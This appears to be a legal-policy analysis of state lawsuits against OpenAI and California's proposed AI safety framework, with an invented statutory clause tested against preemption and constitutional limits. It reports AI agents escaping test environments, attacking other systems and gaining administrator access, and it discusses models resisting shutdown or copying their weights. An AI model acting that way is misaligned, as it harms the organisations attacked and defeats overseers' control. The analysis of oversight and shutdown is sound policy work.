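Nuisance law is a little more flexible. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste dump above an abandoned mine before anyone had been hurt, because harm was highly probable. One justice wrote separately that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. That reasoning would help an AI plaintiff a great deal, but it was not the court's rule. The village's experts also explained how the ground might sink and let the chemicals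 escape, and an AI plaintiff would need similarly specific evidence about a particular model.

Attorneys general have an advantage over private plaintiffs in seeking injunctions. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that if a government body will probably win a case under a law that authorizes injunctions, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm, and a developer ordered to stop training would certainly argue this.

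### Florida's request for outside approval

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The complaint contains ten counts, all under Florida law, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model to one week to launch a day before Google's rival product, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

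The complaint seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and permanent orders against misleading claims and the unlawful collection of children's data. It does not seek an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

Attorney General James Uthmeier added that request on September 28, two months after the Hugging Face hack became public. He asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In the same motion, he sought five other orders, including ones on minors' access to ChatGPT and features that prolong conversations.

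Bloomberg Law described the request as prior authorization for new models, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. The requirement would be stricter than the prior approval in any state bill so far, because OpenAI would need permission to develop a model as well as to release it.

Uthmeier relied heavily on Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him describing the motion as a rare one "where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it". The argument is clever, but Altman wanted the whole industry to slow down, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI replied that it supports policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big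 Tech*.

OpenAI also told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had announced the pause on September 25, three days before Florida filed the motion, so the motion did not cause it. OpenAI would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It is unclear whether training has resumed, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), from mid-November, doesn't mention the pause.

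OpenAI could argue that the pause makes an emergency order unnecessary. Florida would answer that the company can end the pause whenever it likes, and courts are usually reluctant to let a defendant avoid an order by pausing voluntarily.

A bigger difficulty for Florida is that its motion doesn't match its complaint. Most of the complaint concerns what ChatGPT tells its users, but the motion asks the court to stop work on models that nobody has used yet. A temporary order normally preserves the plaintiff's chance to win at trial what it has already requested, so OpenAI can object that Florida is now asking for more than it did in June. Florida could amend its complaint to match the motion.

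OpenAI's defenses in private lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University suggest how it will respond to Florida's claims on the merits. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its arguments that a chatbot company is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, a defense that a victim's widow disputes in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026). If a judge agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida would probably lose its two product liability counts but could continue with its deception claims.

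The Wall Street Journal's late October account of the case mentions no ruling on the motion, and it appears to be still pending.

### Eight more states

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, and that the chatbot coached users to harm themselves or others. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

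The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want courts to forbid OpenAI to build self-improving models unless the company can make sure that such models share human values.

That demand would be very difficult to turn into a court order. There is no accepted test for whether a model shares human values, and people disagree about what those values are. It is also unclear when a model counts as improving itself, since developers already use their models to write code for later ones. If a judge granted the request as worded, OpenAI might be unable to comply.

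OpenAI answered that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026). That responds to the allegations about children but not the demand about self-improving models. The cases are less than two months old, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) was still introducing them to lawyers on December 4.

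### California and the nonprofits

California's suit of November 16 is the first by a state over the cyberattacks themselves, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims the attacks interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services. He wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely and pay for its violations. Neither Reuters nor NPR reports that he asked for an outsider to approve new models.

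This case fits the test for an injunction better than Florida's. Bonta can point to more than 80 alleged losses of control, which makes another look likely. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, some agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems. If Bonta proves this, a judge could reasonably order better isolation and monitoring during tests.

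The same evidence would not justify holding back a model over the risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's objection that every major lab has the same problem is a weak legal defense, because a company usually cannot excuse a nuisance by showing that its competitors cause one too. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

The nonprofits' lawsuit has the broadest aim. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) on November 12. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) says the groups want to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the goal as a halt to further development.

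The nonprofits sued five companies at once, which avoids the complaint that they are singling out one developer. But they may struggle to show that they have a right to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A private plaintiff in a public nuisance case must usually have suffered an injury that the rest of the public did not. A general fear of catastrophe would satisfy neither rule. The case is three weeks old, so the court probably won't decide these points soon.

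### A lawsuit compared with a statute

An attorney general can sue without waiting for a legislature's vote or a governor's signature, but getting an order may still take months. OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law by citing a federal children's privacy statute, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The case did not return to state court until September, and Florida filed its motion 17 weeks after its complaint.

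California's 2020 case against Uber and Lyft is an example of a faster lawsuit. The state sued the companies in May for treating drivers as contractors, and in August a judge ordered them to treat drivers as employees. But an appeals court paused the order, and voters changed the law in November before the order could take effect. The judge in that case also had a detailed statute to apply, whereas no such statute specifies how safe an AI model must be.

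Without a standard to apply, a court's lack of expertise becomes a serious problem. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge could not simply order "third-party approval". The judge would have to specify who may give approval, which tests they must run and what result is good enough. Legislatures and agencies have found those questions hard even with expert staff and public hearings.

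Attorneys general also depend on outside help. At least six states had earlier hired private law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Florida's complaint against OpenAI lists lawyers from Keller Postman. Such firms know how to run a large lawsuit, but the state would still need technical experts to assess a model.

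A settlement could solve part of this problem. When Microsoft settled the federal government's antitrust case in the early 2000s, it accepted a three-person technical committee with access to its source code. OpenAI could similarly agree to let named evaluators test each new model before release. This may be the most realistic way for a lawsuit to get a developer to demonstrate safety before release, since the company would help write the terms and have less reason to challenge them under the Constitution.

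Courts may also disagree. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. With ten state cases against OpenAI, one judge could require outside testing while another dismissed the same kind of claim. State statutes can conflict too, but each covers every developer above its threshold, while a court order generally binds only the companies in the case.

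The geographic limits on statutes also apply to court orders. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. A Florida judge who barred a company from developing models would be controlling work in San Francisco, so Florida would have a stronger case for an order that barred the company from offering untested models to Floridians.

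### Whether Congress would stop these lawsuits

These lawsuits use general laws, so they are less exposed to preemption than a statute about AI. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court and rejected OpenAI's argument for "complete preemption", a doctrine that turns certain state claims into federal ones. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defense.

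The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have preserved most of these claims because it exempted general laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less clear, though a general ban on deception or nuisance is not among the state duties that Section 9(b) displaces.

The July bill might still cover some court orders. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the federal clause on medical devices also blocked ordinary injury lawsuits. OpenAI could use similar reasoning against Florida's request, because the bill defines an outside audit to include approval as a condition of release. California's request for safer testing would be easier to defend, especially if the court did not require an outside audit.

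Representative Trahan's November outline would protect both requests if a court found them more protective than the federal rules. The Senate plan's effect would depend on whether it exempted general laws. A state choosing between a lawsuit and a statute could reasonably sue first over harm that has already happened, then use the evidence it obtains to write the release rule.

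## A worked example: California's November 2026 proposals put through each test

Two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by California's Government Operations Agency. It recommends that the state set safety standards for AI developers, require outside testing of their models, and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model. These proposals are not yet law, but they are specific enough to draft as statutory clauses and check against each legal limit.

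### From the September order to the November report

Newsom ordered the work on September 18, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. He gave the agency and the Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he wanted to know how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch". SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, also included outside audits and a shutdown capability.

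Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the agency as outside experts. The report mainly recommends that the state, not each company, should set minimum standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State-licensed independent verification organizations would do the testing. They would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

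The companies would carry the burden of proof. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that if a company could not prove it was meeting the standards, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did. That is stricter than requiring audits but milder than requiring prior approval, because a company could keep releasing models until a court stepped in. Newsom's announcement does not propose that officials approve each release.

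Developers would have to report any loss of control within 48 hours, even if it hurt nobody. A company that spends heavily on AI research would count as a large developer whatever its revenue, which would close the gap in current law for well-funded start-ups. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not job losses, discrimination or harm to children.

### Reactions and the legislative calendar

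Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, but did not mention limits on AI that designs its successors.

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) is a page of praise for the report published by Newsom's office, so it covers little of the opposition. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, one of the admirers quoted there, pointed out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. CalMatters reported that Anthropic was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation. The campaign AI Special Session thinks the report is too cautious about automated AI research. Business groups will probably think the opposite, since several opposed even SB 53.

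As of December 5, the legislature had no pending bill based on the report. All unfinished bills died on November 30, and members can introduce new ones from December 7, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills, but he did not name them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) mentions two likely candidates: Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also plans an executive order that would let agencies start preparing before any bill passes, although it cannot give them powers that require a statute.

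Newsom wanted the legislation passed within 30 days. He argued that leaving it to the next administration would delay it by five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The new legislature will probably not meet that deadline, because it plans to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then leave until January 4, the day Becerra takes office.

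When the rules start depends on the procedure Becerra chooses. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A special-session law could take effect immediately, as Wolffe reports, but the state constitution allows this only for urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Other special-session laws take effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, so they could pass an urgency bill alone if they lost very few votes.

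### An invented clause and an invented developer

The following clause is invented, and nobody has proposed it. It combines the report's state standards and outside testing into a condition on release.

> (a) A large frontier developer shall not deploy a new frontier model that fails a catastrophic risk standard adopted by the Government Operations Agency.
>
> (b) At least 30 days before deployment, the developer shall file with the agency, and publish, a licensed verification organization's report on whether the model meets each standard.

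This is a release standard that also requires an outside report. Without subdivision (a), it would be only an audit duty, because the developer could file a damning report and release the model anyway. If (a) instead prohibited deployment "until the agency approves the model in writing", it would be a prior-approval requirement.

The developer, Tamarisk, is invented too. It has its offices and computers in Austin, Texas, and earned $3 billion last year. It trained its new model with 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the threshold. About 12 percent of its users live in California, and it expects the model to bring in an extra $900 million a year, including $108 million from Californians. It files its report on March 1, 2029, and plans to release the model 30 days later, on March 31. A Texas company is a harder case for California than one in San Francisco, because the state has little authority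 over work done in Texas.

### Federal law

With no federal statute in force, Tamarisk would have almost no basis for a preemption claim. Wiblin reports hearing from Washington that there is almost no chance of federal preemption until the new Congress meets. But Congress could pass a law before 2029 that preempts a clause applying that year.

Subdivision (b) is the vulnerable part, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act would override a state's requirement for an outside report before release. Tamarisk would then argue that (a) was invalid too, because the state had designed the two parts to work together and, without (b), could not find out whether a model had failed.

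California could answer that it enforces many prohibitions without requiring a report in advance. Its attorney general can investigate a complaint and issue a subpoena, as Bonta did with OpenAI. The legislature should make that intention explicit:

> (c) Subdivision (a) remains in force if federal law displaces subdivision (b). A developer may then show compliance with evidence it has filed with a federal agency.

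The July bill would require developers that earn $5 billion or more to have a licensed assessor judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Tamarisk earns less than that, so if federal law displaced (b), it would still face a yearly audit, but no outsider would have to make that judgment about its new model.

### Other states' customers

The worst drafting mistake in the clause is the word "deploy". As written, (a) could stop Tamarisk from selling a failed model to a bank in Ohio, and (b) would make the bank wait 30 days for a report filed in Sacramento. Some 88 percent of Tamarisk's users live outside California. *Ross* protects conditions on sales to a state's own residents, so both subdivisions should apply when a developer decides to:

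> offer a new frontier model to a person in this state

The report's plan for testing during training is harder to apply to Tamarisk, which trains its models in Texas. California would have weak grounds for ordering an evaluator into an Austin office. It could instead prohibit anyone from offering Californians a model that had not passed certain tests during training, wherever the training took place. Tamarisk would object that this regulates Texas indirectly. But California's pork law also depended on what farmers in other states did before their pork reached California, and it survived a legal challenge.

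A court could still weigh the clause's costs under *Pike*. Suppose the outside tests cost $15 million and the 30-day wait delays the launch by the full 30 days. If Tamarisk delayed the launch only in California, it would lose about $9 million in sales, for a total cost of $24 million, or 0.8 percent of its annual revenue. A nationwide delay would raise the total to $89 million, or 3 percent. The cost could be lower, because Tamarisk might need March to prepare the launch anyway.

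Tamarisk's lawyers could quote the plan's supporters to make the law look like national policy. Wiblin suggests that California's government could matter more than any other in the world, and Newsom has described the state as filling a vacuum left by Washington. The legislature would do better to put findings in the bill about the Californian hospitals, ports and water systems that an attack could disable.

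### Publishing the results

Subdivision (b) requires Tamarisk to publish someone else's opinion about whether its product could contribute to a catastrophe. Tamarisk would cite the Ninth Circuit's November ruling on climate reports. Mintz's *Ninth Circuit Approves California’s Core Carbon Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the court relied heavily on *Stolfi*, its 2025 decision on drug companies' reports to Oregon, when it allowed the purely factual reports. The clause should likewise limit what companies must publish to facts about their own products.

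California's legislature has already had to make this kind of repair. In August it passed AB 2246, which replaced a children's online safety law. The lawmakers removed the risk assessments that the Ninth Circuit had found unconstitutional and required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children, according to Mondaq's *California Legislation* (2026). In other words, they gave up the compelled report and kept a duty to act. Tamarisk's publication duty could similarly shrink to:

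> The verification organization shall file its full report with the agency in confidence. The developer shall publish only the name, date and score of each test.

The California Legislature exempted some of SB 53's filings from the state's public records law, and the new report would need the same exemption. If the agency published its own summary instead, it might leave out information that made the agency look bad.

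The pending appeal over AB 2013 will affect (b) more than (a), since (a) does not make anyone speak. Against (a), Tamarisk would claim a prior restraint, and California would reply that it cares only what people can do with the model. That reply would be unconvincing if a later administration could adopt a standard on political bias, so the clause should rule that out:

> A standard shall measure the help a model gives toward causing a catastrophe, or dangerous acts by the model itself. No standard may depend on the opinions a model expresses.

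### Running the system

Even a constitutional rule could fail if the state is not ready to apply it. California does not have to finish its selection criteria for verifiers under SB 813 until 2028, and Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Tamarisk's example is therefore set in 2029. A bill that took effect earlier would need to start with fewer tests, or developers would have to delay releases until someone could test their models.

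Thirty days is also far too short if the evaluator starts work on March 1. It is more reasonable under the continuous oversight the report recommends, because the evaluator would already know the model and the agency would need March only to read the results. The legislature would still have to settle the question Bullock raised, preferably by having the agency assign evaluators from its list.

Suppose that on March 20 Tamarisk fixes a fault by training the model a little more. The tested model is now not quite the one it will release. If every change restarted the 30 days, Tamarisk might never launch, but if no change did, it could file a report on a weak model and release a stronger one. A workable middle course would be:

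> A developer that changes a model after filing shall repeat each test whose result the change could reasonably affect, and file the new result before release.

The penalty is also too small to stop a release. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Tamarisk expects to earn that much from the new model in California in less than four days. The clause should let the attorney general ask a court to halt the offer and should impose a separate penalty for each day it continues.

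Putting the burden of proof on developers, as the report recommends, would make enforcement easier, but the bill must define what they have to prove. Tamarisk could prove that its model passed five named tests under specified conditions, and the clause should require no more than that.

Now suppose the evaluator finds that novices using the model did much better at a harmless laboratory task than the state's standard allows. Under the audit duty, Tamarisk would publish the score and could release the model on March 31. Under the release standard, it would have to improve its safeguards and test again, or keep the model from Californians while serving the other 88 percent of its users. It could also release the model in California, argue that the test was wrong, and risk losing in court. Under prior approval, it could not release the model in California while disputing the test, and it would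 have to wait for the agency even if the model had passed. That version therefore needs a deadline after which the model is approved if the agency has not decided.

### The clause under three federal situations

The table assumes that the legislature has made all the changes above and that a federal ceiling would cover both outside testing and release decisions.

| Version of the clause | No federal statute | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
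|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duty | Likely to stand | Likely to stand if more protective than the federal audit | Displaced |
| Release standard | Probably stands for hosted models, doubtful for published weights | Same as with no statute | Displaced, though it might survive a narrower ceiling like the July FRONTIER Act |
| Prior approval | Could easily fail on free speech | Same as with no statute | Displaced |

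A federal floor would not automatically help California with its constitutional problems. Congress cannot waive the First Amendment, but it can authorize states to burden interstate commerce if it says so unmistakably. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a clause merely preserving existing state powers was not enough. If California's allies in Congress want to protect a release standard, they should add a sentence saying that states may restrict models offered to their residents even if the restriction burdens interstate commerce.

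### Emergency shutdown

The shutdown power covers dangers that appear after testing or despite it, so California could adopt the power with any version of the clause or without it. The state could order a developer to halt a model if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power is for cases where the developer cannot or will not contain the danger.

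An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and they would have to lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterward.

Wiblin expects companies to challenge this power under the Due Process Clause, which generally entitles them to a hearing before the government takes away their property or stops their business. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a dangerous coal mine immediately. The law set out when inspectors could act, and mine owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. California should copy that deadline, because "judicial review" without a date could leave a company closed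 for months:

> A court shall decide a developer's request to suspend a shutdown order within five days.

Suppose that in June 2029 Tamarisk's agents break into a hospital network in Fresno from computers in Texas. California has a strong interest in stopping them because the harm is in California. It could order Tamarisk to cut off those agents, and probably to suspend the agent product until the company found the cause. It would have much more trouble justifying an order to switch off an ordinary chatbot for customers in Ohio. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure should keep officials from going that far, and it would help the state defend against Commerce Clause and First Amendment challenges.

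Slow reporting may be a bigger problem than legality. The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, so a report filed 15 days after discovery would have come too late to stop it. A 48-hour deadline might leave the state a day or two to act if the developer noticed the attack quickly, but a faster attack would be over before any official read the report.

The companies' own shutdown plans may therefore protect the public more than the state's power to give orders. Under the report's proposals, an independent evaluator would check each plan, and the developer would have to test how the plan could fail. According to Wiblin, for example, the model might resist or copy its weights to another computer, or an outsider might get hold of the controls. A developer can demonstrate much of its plan before release by switching the model off in a drill, timing the shutdown, and checking whether any copies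 are still running. The drill does not prove that a shutdown will work against a model that has prepared for one, but it is far more direct evidence than a developer can offer about most catastrophic risks.

### Limits on AI that designs its successors

The report's most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they give to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it concluded that the research created a material risk of catastrophe. The agency wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session wants a cap now because it fears the danger may not be clear until it is too late to act.

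A release rule cannot prevent this, since a company could use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. The quarterly reports should be fairly easy to defend because they cover facts about a company's own operations. The cap would be harder to defend. California could apply it with some confidence to researchers working in San Francisco, but Tamarisk would have a strong argument that the state has no authority over how the company uses its computers in Austin.

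Wiblin warns that companies could evade the cap by relabeling their AI research unless the law defines the term carefully. Capping the share of computing power used for automated research also doesn't limit the amount. Suppose Tamarisk has 100,000 AI chips and uses 30,000 of them for automated research. A 20 percent cap would force it down to 20,000. If it then doubled its total to 200,000 chips, it could use 40,000 for automated research, more than before the cap. The statute should let the state limit the amount of computing power as well as the share.

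Quarterly reports may also be too slow. Wiblin thinks AI progress could become ten times as fast, or faster, once AI systems do nearly all of the research. At ten times today's speed, the three months between reports would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The state would need at least monthly figures before that point to impose the cap in time.
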